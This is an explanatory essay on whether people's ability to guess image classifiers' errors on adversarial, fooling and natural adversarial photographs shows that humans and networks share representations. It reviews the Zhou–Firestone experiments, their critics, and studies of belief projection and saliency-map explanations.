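# Does foreseeing a neural network's errors show that people share its representations?

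## What would it mean for people and neural networks to share a representation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the 2010s, networks that name the objects in photographs came close to human accuracy on standard tests, and some psychologists and neuroscientists began using them as models of human vision. These networks also make errors that strike people as absurd, yet people can often guess, better than chance, which images will cause an error and what the wrong answer will be. Researchers disagree about whether this ability shows that people and networks represent the world alike, in good part because "alike" can mean several things.

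In this debate, a representation is an internal state that encodes an input and that a person or network uses in later judgments. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree. They trace the underlying worry to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. Psychologists mostly have to infer a person's internal states from behaviour, whereas researchers can inspect every number in a network.

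### From pixels to a label

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, receives a photograph as a grid of 227 by 227 points with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers in all. These pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the total on if it is above zero. Units in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers respond to larger patterns. The last layer before the output holds 4,096 of these totals, called activations. This list of numbers, or the list from any earlier layer, is the network's representation of the image. Training adjusts the weights on 1.3 million photographs from a collection called ImageNet, each with one of 1,000 labels, until the right label tends to get the highest score. The copy of AlexNet used in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily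 Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) still had an error rate of 42.6%.

The final step turns the 4,096 activations into 1,000 scores, one per label, and then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax gives label *i* the share exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ᵢ is the label's score. The network outputs the label with the largest share, and engineers call that share the network's confidence. If an image's scores are 12 for "bagel", 8 for "pretzel" and 0 for each of the other 998 labels, the confidence in "bagel" is 97.6%. Subtracting 10 from every score would not change the percentages, because they depend only on the differences between scores. High confidence therefore means that one label scored well above the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the image looks much like a bagel, or like anything else.

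A classifier of this kind also cannot abstain. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that AlexNet cannot answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", which is close to what a person might want to say about some patterns that it labels "crossword puzzle".

### Three kinds of adversarial image

A perturbed image is a photograph or handwritten digit that someone has altered so that a network changes its label while people normally keep theirs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the name "adversarial examples". They had expected networks to withstand such changes, since a tiny alteration cannot change what a picture shows. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the classifier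 GoogLeNet labels a panda a gibbon after a change too faint to see.

For each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in the image, a program works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the network's error. It then shifts every number once, by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the error. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*), where *J* is the measure of error that training reduces. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such small shifts matter because units add up their inputs. If *n* inputs have weights of average size *m*, the shifts together can move the sum by ε*mn*. With weights averaging 0.01 and 150,000 inputs, that comes to 10.5, although each input contributes very little. The recipe also works on models that are not deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it, with a larger step, to a model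 that has one weight per pixel and tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The panda is still the standard example, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses it on its opening page.

Fooling images are synthetic patterns, made without a photograph, that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Nguyen and colleagues made theirs by simulated evolution. Their program kept the highest-scoring image for each of AlexNet's 1,000 labels, altered one of these at random, ran the result through the network, and let it replace the stored image for any label on which it scored higher. When the program altered pixels one by one, the images looked like television static, and after 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, though 45 labels had an image at 99% or more. When it altered a formula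 that draws the picture and tends to produce symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. One image made with the formula is an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019) report in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that the network's second-ranked label for it is "pretzel".

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis for why a blob can score so well is that a classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between its labels, so an image can fall on the bagel side of a boundary without resembling any photograph of a bagel. On this account, an image needs only the features that set one label apart from the other 999. Their "starfish", for example, has the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. They also tried retraining the network with a 1,001st label reserved for fooling images, and its median confidence in newly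 bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put the new label on 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula to look like real things. It had learned the style of the drawings more than the absence of an object. The remedy failed altogether for a network that classifies digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that many networks misclassify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, removed those that networks of one common design, ResNet-50, classified correctly, filtered the rest further, and picked 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, a design not used in the selection, labelled about 2% of the whole collection correctly, while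 ordinary classifiers of the time scored above 90% on standard photographs of the same 200 classes. Many of the errors have a visible cause. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers also apply the label "sundial" to shadows, and *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) gives the example of a bird labelled "sundial" because of its shadow.

### How the errors came to look alien

Nguyen and colleagues called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and others adopted the phrase. Firestone collects some of the conclusions that researchers drew from adversarial images in the following years. One group wrote of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines", and another concluded that deep networks do not build human-like intermediate representations. Goodfellow and colleagues had already said that classifiers which fail on perturbed images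 are "not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared what such classifiers learn to a Potemkin village, or false front, because it works only on natural photographs.

The fooling-image paper qualifies its most quoted phrase by noting that some of the images, including the bagel, are recognisable once a viewer knows the label. But Zhou and Firestone observe that hardly anyone had tested the assumption that people can't recognise these images. When they tested it, people picked the network's label more often than chance, though other psychologists dispute the size and meaning of this result.

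Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, define a fooling example as an input that a classifier assigns one of its labels but a person calls "unrecognizable". The classifier doesn't have "unrecognizable" as an option, so some of the gap between their answers comes from the response options rather than from how they process the image.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image, but they attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens, because the change in such images is often too small to alter a single pixel on a monitor. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reply that acuity cannot be the main explanation, because other attacks change an object's pose or colour in plain view and still mislead networks. That seems right. When a person easily names a turned object that a network gets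 wrong, that is much better evidence about the person's concepts than their failure to respond to a change that never reached their eye.

### Four claims

The argument that neural networks process images in an alien way starts with their labels. People would not call a certain image a bagel, as the network does, so the network does not process images as they do, and therefore lacks their concepts. The opposing argument can also start with labels, reasoning that because people can guess the network's label, they share the representation behind it. Both arguments involve four separate claims.

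1. People can predict the label that a network will give.
2. People give the same answer themselves.
3. The two systems arrange items alike internally, with the same images close together and the same images far apart.
4. The two systems have the same concept, so that they agree on new and odd cases too.

In the last claim, a concept is a way of sorting cases that extends to new ones and supports inference. Someone who has the concept of a bagel can attach the word to pictures, and also expects a bagel to be edible and to go stale.

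People might predict an answer that they would not give. Suppose a person hears that a machine labelled the orange-yellow blob either "bagel" or "pinwheel" and has to guess which. The person correctly guesses "bagel", because bagels are orange-yellow, but would call the picture "a blob" if asked what it shows. Teachers similarly foresee their pupils' mistakes in subtraction without making them. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can report either kind of resemblance, while a classifier has one sort of output for both. An experimenter can put people in the classifier's position by making them choose from its list of labels, and Firestone recommends such constraints to make the comparison fair. But people who must choose from the list cannot show that they know when something is not a bagel, which is a large part of knowing what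 a bagel is.

Even if the person and AlexNet both answer "bagel", the person may have relied on colour and AlexNet on pieces of curved edge. Nguyen and colleagues found that in many of their images, extra copies of a repeated element slightly raised the network's confidence, and they inferred that networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of objects. AlexNet might then represent the blob as similar to photographs of bagels, while the person represents it as similar to other abstract swirls.

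Comparisons between networks show that this gap between output and internals does occur. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) took pairs of networks with different training histories and gave both members of each pair the same further training. After 10,000 updates their average accuracies were 98.60% and 98.48%, but an index of the internal differences left by their histories was 0.153, clearly above zero. Their behaviour was not identical, though, since they still disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks whose outputs do match. Each takes the position of a point and returns a colour, so a single picture of a skull shows everything the network does. The network trained by the standard method draws the skull faultlessly but handles the two sides of the face by separate, tangled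 pathways, while another network that draws the same skull represents the symmetry once. If two networks can match in all their outputs and still differ inside, a network and a brain can too.

People and a network may also arrange images similarly without sharing a concept. Suppose a person and a network both place the blob near bagels, a little further from pretzels and far from school buses. Both are then shown a bagel dyed blue and a bagel made of rubber. A person who thinks of a bagel as something baked for eating would count the blue one but not the rubber one. A network that had learned "golden ring" would do the opposite, and the original distances would not have revealed this difference. Dujmović and colleagues tested this reasoning. They argue that if people and a network shared a representation of a category, every fooling image the network assigns to that category should persuade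 people about equally well. They found that some of the images persuaded people more than others.

The same caution applies to language. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, contain information that helps predict people's brain responses to speech. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) concludes that even strong prediction is not enough to show that a model represents meaning as people do, because it can capture broad regularities and still organise and weight particular dimensions of meaning differently from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise report in their review of the field that closer representational alignment does not always lead to more similar behaviour.

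Different answers do not prove different representations. Firestone remarks that two people in front of Michelangelo's *David* may say "man" and "marble" without any radical difference in their vision. He borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does under the constraints of the moment. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Similarly, a network that outputs "bagel" where a person says "blob" might have a representation much like the person's and lack only the means to express it. Limits on output do not explain every difference, however. Nine networks of the AlexNet family stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even though people and machines had the same two possible answers, and Firestone accepts that failure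 as a deep one.

Anyone who has to catch an AI system's mistakes has reason to care which of the four claims holds. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* that human oversight depends on people knowing when the system is likely to err, and that people tend to assume it decides as they do. If they can predict its errors only in familiar kinds of cases, they will miss errors in unfamiliar ones, including cases that depend on a concept such as harm. This is one reason to examine a network's internal representations directly, an approach that *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) discusses alongside behavioural testing.

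## Can people guess what a network sees in an adversarial image?

Most people who see the orange-yellow blob beside the words "bagel" and "pinwheel" can guess which label AlexNet gave it. This is an easy case of the first of the four claims, that people can predict a network's label. The evidence on harder cases comes mainly from one set of experiments, which Zhou and Firestone ran at Johns Hopkins University, and a long argument about them. Dujmović and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, reanalysed the data, ran five experiments of their own and reached a nearly opposite conclusion.

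### The "think like a machine" task

Zhou and Firestone recruited people online and told them about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants then saw pictures that had produced such answers and guessed the machine's label for each one. The first seven experiments had 200 participants each, and the eighth had 400. The researchers excluded anyone who quit early or whose typical response took less than a second, but the results held when these people were included.

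The first experiment used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved using a formula. Under each image, participants saw AlexNet's label and a foil, a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to prefer the random label for only three of the 48 images.

People could often pick the network's label over a random one by colour alone, so Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob. Agreement with the network fell to 62%. In a third experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once and picked the network's label about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

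People who are trying to think like a machine might give answers they would never give for themselves, so in the next experiment Zhou and Firestone dropped the story about the machine and asked "What is this?", with the same 48 labels to choose from. Agreement was again about 10%. They infer that people agree with the network's labels and do not merely predict them. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalyses the public data, raises the possibility that participants had been saying what the pictures looked like all along and had never modelled the machine. Either way, prediction and labelling gave nearly the same result here. But people still had to choose from a list, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the images without some idea of the options.

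The remaining experiments used other kinds of image. In one, participants saw eight squares of television static, a label such as "robin", and five photographs of robins. They had to pick the static that the network called a robin. They succeeded 29% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, and did better on later trials. Zhou and Firestone take this improvement as a sign that practice helps. The blog post suggests that people ruled out images they had already used, since the same eight appeared every time. Elimination could explain the improvement, but it couldn't raise a pure guesser's average score above chance, because someone who pairs eight labels with eight images at random still gets one right on average.

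Another experiment used 100 handwritten digits, altered so that LeNet, a small network that reads digits, misread them. A participant who saw a 4 had to say which of the other nine digits the network had reported, so people were clearly predicting an answer they would not give themselves. They were right 16% of the time, against 11% by chance. According to *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, participants mostly answered "8". That answer is right only when the network read an 8, so this habit would explain the small excess over chance only if the network had misread unusually many of the digits as 8s. The habit does suggest that most people had little idea what the network had detected.

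The last two experiments used attacks on Inception V3, a more accurate classifier than AlexNet. The first used 22 photographs in which a small patch of altered pixels near the border caused the network to misclassify the image. It labeled a subway train a milk can, for example. People preferred the network's label to a random one 73% of the time. The second used 106 computer-drawn objects with surface textures that caused errors from several angles, including an orange that the network labeled a power drill. People saw three views of each object and chose the network's label 60% of the time. Chance was 50% in both experiments.

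### Counting agreement

Zhou and Firestone reported average agreement only for their first experiment. For the others, they relied on the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. The table shows this share alongside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Images | Options | Participants analysed | Mean agreement | Chance | Participants above chance |
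|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Network's label and a random foil | 185 | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| The same 48 | Network's first and second choices | 181 | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| The same 48, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 8 static images | Eight images for one label | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
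| 100 altered digits | Nine digits | 164 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with a patch | Network's label and a random foil | 195 | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| 106 altered 3D objects | Network's label and a random foil | 368 | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

Most participants can beat chance even when the average margin is small. In the digit experiment, 89% of participants did better than chance, but on average they beat it by only five percentage points. Zhou and Firestone wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" when they reported the 98% in the first row. A reader could easily take this to mean that people almost always agreed with the network, when nearly everyone agreed with it somewhat more than half the time.

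Dujmović and colleagues show how little the participant measure demands when there are 48 labels. A guesser can expect one match in 48 trials. A participant with two matches therefore counts as agreeing with the network, despite disagreeing 46 times, and counts exactly as much as someone with 48 matches. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. A blindfolded person who picks labels at random gets *k* matches with probability

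C(48, *k*) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials are the matches. This comes to 37.2% for exactly one match and 26.4% for two or more. Half of the first figure plus all of the second is 45%, so the method would class 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing with the network. The real participants, at 88% and 90%, clearly knew something. But not one of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

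In his published review of this critique for the journal eLife, Firestone defended the measure with an analogy. To test the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, one can ask how much weight the dieters lost on average, or how many of them lost any. The second question suits the claim well, because an average could hide a few people who lost a lot and many who gained a little. He and Zhou had wanted to test the claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", so it mattered whether nearly everyone beat chance. He also noted that 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% that readers would assume. Both points are sound, but neither makes 10% a high level of agreement.

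The blog post applied a stricter measure, counting only participants whose individual scores were significantly above chance. The share fell from 98% to 81% in the first experiment, from 91% to 31% in the second, and from 81% to 8% for the static images. Each person had only eight trials in the static-image experiment and needed at least five matches to qualify under the post's test, so most people with a real but modest ability would fail. Comparing mean agreement with chance gives a result that is easier to interpret, and by that measure people beat chance in all eight experiments.

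### What had the experiments set out to show?

The dispute is partly about how much Firestone and Zhou originally claimed. In the published review, Firestone says they concluded only that intuition is a better guide to a network's errors than people had imagined, and that the images are not wholly unrecognisable. He quotes a message in which Nguyen accepts that his own famous phrase "might have been an overstatement". Firestone sees no conflict between his conclusion and the critics' results, because agreement stayed above chance in their own table.

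Dujmović and colleagues answer that Nguyen's team never said all their images were unrecognisable, only that such images can be made. A few examples are enough to show that. They also quote stronger statements from Zhou and Firestone's article, such as that human and machine classification are "robustly related", and that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the network's first choice from its second. The article contains both these bold conclusions and the cautious one, which the evidence supports and nobody in the dispute now denies. Whether the bold conclusions hold depends on why people agreed with the network when they did.

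### The effect of the wrong answers

Suppose a person looks at one of the 48 images and can tell only that it shows something round and orange. Four of the 48 labels fit that description, including the network's. With all 48 labels on the screen, the person guesses among those four and matches the network 25% of the time.

Now the experimenter shows only the network's label and one random foil. Of the 47 possible foils, 44 are not round and orange, so the person rejects them. If the foil is one of the other three, the person has to guess. The expected score is 44/47 + (3/47 × 1/2), or about 97%. If the experimenter instead shows the network's label with all three round, orange foils, the expected score is 25%, which is chance. The person sees the same thing in the image in every case, so the difference in scores comes only from the wrong answers offered.

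The same reasoning can reconcile the real scores of 74% with two labels and 10% with 48. People would get both scores if they could narrow the labels down to six, including the network's, on 54% of the images and guessed at random on the rest. The true pattern was surely less tidy, but agreement did vary between images in roughly this way. Dujmović and colleagues looked at the "What is this?" data image by image. A few images, such as one that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence", look like the object named, and many people chose the right label. Others have a feature that fits several labels, such as the repeated rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images, they describe agreement as at or below chance. Firestone objects that agreement was numerically above chance on 39 images, so about a dozen of those 21 must have been above chance by too little to be statistically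 significant.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people were making educated guesses from such features. They took ten of the 48 images and chose three foils for each that seemed to share an obvious feature with it. For example, the network labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". A hundred people who saw these foils agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. Another hundred saw the same images with random foils and agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had picked its label with over 99% confidence from all 1,000 labels, including the three foils.

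Firestone calls this close to "double-dipping", because the researchers are human and could pick the foils that other people would find tempting. Agreement was still significantly above chance, and he and Zhou had never claimed that people would rank the network's label first among 1,000. The researchers concede the danger and tried to limit it by leaving out closely related labels, such as "acoustic guitar" for an image labelled "electric guitar". They do not claim that people would be at chance with all 1,000 labels on display. They consider the drop from 49.8% to 28.5% the important result.

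This result matters because it shows that what people see in these images usually doesn't single out one category, even though the network settles on one. But neither 28.5% nor 74% measures people's general ability. Random foils make the task easier than the network's, and foils chosen to resemble the image can make it harder than a typical choice between labels.

Zhou and Firestone's second experiment was an earlier attempt to deal with this problem, and its result, 62% against a chance level of 50%, was their evidence for "deeper features". Its weakness is that the foil was the network's second choice. When a network gives its first choice over 99% confidence, its second has less than 1%. "Pretzel" happens to be a good rival to "bagel", but a label can come second without looking plausible to a person. In the review, Firestone says he also thinks participants were making educated guesses.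 The authors reply that his article presented the second experiment as evidence against that explanation, and the article's wording supports them.

### Confidence

People are also much less sure of their answers than networks are. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a short forerunner of the later critique, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked participants to rate their confidence after each choice. The ratings were far below the network's 99.6%, and the paper lists this among the differences between people and networks.

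The comparison between a network's confidence and a person's is weaker than it seems. Zhou and Firestone suggest treating a group of participants as one classifier, with each person's choice as a vote, and applying softmax to the votes as a network does to its scores. The group might then come out as highly confident too. Suppose 167 people choose among eight options, and 48 of them choose one option while 17 choose each of the others. Softmax gives the leading option practically 100% when applied to these counts, but about 15% when applied to the shares of the vote, 0.29 and 0.10. Because the result depends on the units, the suggestion doesn't show that the group is confident, but it does show that a network's 99% and a person's feeling of certainty are not measured on the same scale.

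### Other images of the same thing

How well people do also depends on the image. In their 2019 paper, Dujmović and colleagues gave people ten labels to choose from, and agreement with the network ranged from 5% for one patterned fooling image to 59% for another.

In the later study, Dujmović and colleagues expected that if people and the network share a category, different images with that label would be equally persuasive. To test this, they showed a hundred people the five fooling images that Nguyen's team had published for each of ten categories, and asked them to pick the images most and least like the category. Two new groups of a hundred people each then saw either the ten best or the ten worst images, with the network's label and three other labels chosen at random. Agreement with the network was well above chance (25%) for the best images and below it for the worst, though the network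 was equally confident about both. In an earlier round, which used images the researchers had chosen themselves, agreement on "tile roof" dropped from 75% with one image to about 17% with another.

Firestone replies that he and Zhou had predicted this. They had written that an attack may always yield a mixture of images that people can and can't decipher, and they had used the images that Nguyen's team displayed rather than selecting their own. It is no surprise that someone who deliberately looks for bad examples finds some. That is a fair defence of the claim about how people do on average, but his critics were asking whether people and the network agree about a category or only about certain pictures. The below-chance score is hard to explain if they agree about the category, because with the worst images people tended to think that a random label fitted better than the network's.

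Agreement also depends on the kind of image. Dujmović and colleagues showed 198 people four sets of fooling images, each with ten labels to choose from. Two sets came from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and people chose the network's label for these about 26% of the time, against 10% by chance. The other two came from a network that classifies handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the formula-drawn images in this group contain hints of the digit. For example, images that the network labels as a 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those it labels as a 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. People made little use of these hints. Agreement was 13.5% for the formula-drawn digits and 10.4% for the static ones. Participants also generally favored the answers "0" and "1", and without the images most affected by this, average agreement was 10.2%.

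Firestone suspected that unfamiliar labels had made people do worse on the ImageNet sets. One image with a red patch in the middle was labeled "lesser panda", and he predicted that more people would have agreed with "red panda", another name for the same animal. The authors answered that people also did badly with "cheetah", "stopwatch" and "soccer ball". They added that if the word "red" helped because of the red patch, people would again be guessing from a superficial feature.

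### Can poor eyesight explain the failures?

Zhou and Firestone set aside images like the panda because the changes may be too faint for eyes to see or screens to show. They add that such changes are fragile, since rotating the image slightly or resizing it usually restores the original label.

Dujmović and colleagues argue against the acuity explanation by pointing to attacks that change pose or colour. They also make a second argument, about fooling images. The same program produced the images that people deciphered and the ones they didn't, so it would be odd if the network used visible features in the first group and invisible ones in the second. Firestone accepts the second argument for the patterned images but not for static.

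The critics' fourth experiment used images that look like static. They started with random pixels and adjusted them step by step to raise the score of a chosen label, until a network assigned that label more than 99% confidence. They did this for AlexNet and for ResNet-18, a later classifier. Two hundred people then saw three of these images at a time, along with five photographs of the chosen category, and picked the image they thought contained the object. They agreed with the network at the rate expected by chance (33%), and no single image did significantly better. Firestone calls this the most interesting part of the paper and accepts that it shows chance-level performance.

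People can sometimes guess a network's label for an image that looks like static. In Zhou and Firestone's study, they scored 29% on such images, where chance was 12.5%. But those images came from simulated evolution, and on close inspection many have a small object-like shape near the centre.

Firestone again appeals to acuity to explain the new static. In support he cites *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, in which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built properties of the primate retina into the network they attacked. The resulting changes swayed people's judgments of briefly flashed images. Dujmović and colleagues respond that this effect was small, lowering people's accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

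"Acuity" may be the wrong word for what people lack here, since anyone can see the individual specks in an image of static. But people apparently can't add up a slight bias across tens of thousands of specks, which a network's weighted sums do well. Dujmović and colleagues blame non-robust features, patterns that predict a label in the training data but that a tiny change to the image destroys. They also describe an experiment in which their own group added a single pixel that indicated the category to a set of training photographs. The networks learned to sort the photographs by that pixel and ignored everything else. If Firestone is right that eyes and early vision explain the failure on static, people and networks might still share high-level concepts, but he would have to grant that the network can reach its label from information that people never use.

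### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone turned their view into a general prediction, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target category, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The altered pixels are visible to a physical sensor such as the eye.
2. The image still misleads after changes such as rotation, and it misleads other networks too.
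3. The network under attack recognises a wide range of images about as accurately as people do.

The best evidence that people can guess what a network sees comes from the photographs with a patch. People chose the network's label more often than chance on all 22. This may be because the patches resemble the target. The designers of that attack had remarked that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target, and *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* gives the example of a patch in which one can see a milk jug. Zhou and Firestone mention a similar attack from other researchers, a sticker that makes a network call a banana a toaster and that itself looks much like a toaster. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise sums up earlier research as showing that people may respond to large changes that give clear shape cues. If an attack works by drawing a small toaster, people's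 success shows only that they and the network can both recognise a toaster.

The 3D objects are a better test of the second condition because the network misclassifies them from several angles. The result for these objects was much weaker, at 60% against 50%.

Many of the apparent counterexamples don't meet the conjecture's conditions. The digit reader handles only ten categories. AlexNet is well short of human accuracy, so the patterned fooling images are evidence neither for nor against the conjecture. The critics made each new static image to mislead one particular network, and it might not mislead another.

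The fifth experiment by Dujmović and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. From 10,000 patterned fooling images, they chose 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 93%. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were competitive. The low score is not surprising, because the researchers had based the competitive foils on what 20 other people said the images looked like. Participants were therefore choosing between the networks' answer and answers close to those that people had already given.

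A comparison with the critics' first experiment is more informative. Networks agreed with one another far more on the new images than on the earlier ones. If the features that transfer between networks are also ones that people can recognise, people should have agreed with the networks' labels more often on the new images too, but they did not. In both experiments people agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something in the images, but not what the networks had detected. Before each experiment the critics had removed images that plainly showed their category, so this filter does not obviously favour either set, but it may have removed some of the images that the conjecture is about.

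Whether the fifth experiment supports the conjecture depends on what "resemble" means. It does if an image only has to look more like the target than like a random category, but it counts against the conjecture if the target has to be the category that the image most resembles. The words "tend to" are also vague about how many of the images people should be able to read. A stricter test would use images from a more accurate network, with no filtering by hand, and would fix the foils and the required level of agreement in advance. It would also need human participants to determine which images are readable, because Zhou and Firestone report that even they could not tell beforehand which ones people would decipher.

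## Can people foresee errors on ordinary photographs and questions?

Researchers design perturbed and fooling images to cause errors, but anyone who oversees a network in daily use mostly deals with unaltered photographs and questions. When people know that a network got one of these ordinary inputs wrong, they can often guess what it answered. They are much worse at suspecting an error, because they tend to assume that the network will answer as they would.

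### Unaltered photographs

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone tested people on natural adversarial examples in the five experiments of *When will AI misclassify?*. In the first experiment, people accurately predicted which photographs networks would misclassify. But photographs that many networks misclassify often show an object in an unusual form, so participants could have done well by picking out the odd-looking pictures, without any idea what a network would call them.

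Experiments 2 to 4 rule this out because people had to predict how networks would misclassify the photographs. A beach umbrella made of straw is an odd umbrella, but its oddness alone isn't enough to predict that a network will label it "broom". People anticipated these labels too, so they must have used what the picture resembles as well as how typical it is. In the first four experiments, people chose between two options. In the fifth, they saw photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, as someone monitoring a machine might, and could still anticipate the errors.

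These tasks are easier than real oversight in some ways. A choice between two labels depends heavily on the foil, as it did with fooling images. The photographs are also extreme cases that mislead many networks, so a participant could succeed by knowing which pictures are generally hard for image classifiers, without understanding any particular classifier. Nartker and her co-authors suggest that ordinary people can sense how easy or hard a natural photograph is to classify. This does not settle whether a picture is hard for people and for networks for the same reason.

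### People expect the network to be right

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a photograph and two labels, and predicted which label the classifier ResNet-50 had chosen. When the network had made an error, the other label was the correct one. For example, the network had chosen "flagpole" over "barn" for a photograph of a barn. Nobody told participants which photographs the network had misclassified.

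The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. A participant who flipped a coin would predict half of its answers, whether it was right or wrong. A participant who always recognised the object, and assumed that the network did too, would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors, or 33% overall. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the correct answers and 33% of the errors, or 50% overall. Yang and colleagues call this pattern belief projection, because people project their own judgment onto the machine. It was especially strong for categories that people know well, so people are least likely to foresee the errors that would seem most absurd to them.

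People may have some sense of where a network fails, even though their score of 33% on errors is below chance. They predicted an error on 33% of the photographs where the network had made one, and on only 15% of those where it hadn't. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, these figures would have been about equal. Part of the gap may come from people's own confusion, since someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier will sometimes pick the network's wrong label by accident. Still, the figures are consistent with the better results on natural adversarial examples. Asking people how a network misclassified a picture tells them that it was wrong, so they don't make the mistake of assuming it was right.

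### Saliency maps and examples

Yang and colleagues also tested whether two kinds of explanation could weaken this assumption. The first was a saliency map, which marks the parts of a photograph that mattered most for the network's label. To make one, a program repeatedly hides random parts of the photograph and works out which pixels, when visible, tend to lead to that label. In the barn photograph, the map gave more weight to the weathervane, which suggests "flagpole", than to the building. The second was a set of four training photographs, two for each label. A program chose them so that a modified copy of the network would give the original network's answer after learning from those four alone.

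The 66 people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted 44% of the errors instead of 33%, but only 79% of the correct answers instead of 85%. Their overall score rose from 50% to 55%. That gain depends on how often the network errs. If its error rate is *e*, and people behave as they did in the experiment, the share of answers they predict is

- 0.853(1 − *e*) + 0.325*e* without explanations, and
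- 0.789(1 − *e*) + 0.440*e* with them.

The two are equal when *e* is about 0.36. For a network that errs on one photograph in ten, explanations would lower the score from 80% to 75%, and someone who always predicted the correct label would score 90%. An overseer may accept some false alarms in return for catching more errors, but the explanations seem to have made people more suspicious in general without making them much better at telling when the network was wrong. Without explanations, the odds that people predicted an error were 2.8 times as high when there was one as when there wasn't, compared with 2.9 times as high with explanations.

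Folke and colleagues, from the same research group, separated the two kinds of explanation. They divided 160 people into four groups and showed them 89 photographs from 30 categories. The network had labelled about a third of these correctly. The photographs it had misclassified were a mix of standard ImageNet photographs and natural adversarial examples. For instance, it had called an accordion a "vacuum" in a standard photograph and a "breastplate" in an adversarial one. The published coefficients of a statistical model of people's predictions imply the following shares of correct predictions for a typical participant and category, where chance is 50%.

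| The network's answer | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, natural adversarial example | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Wrong, standard photograph | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Right, standard photograph | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

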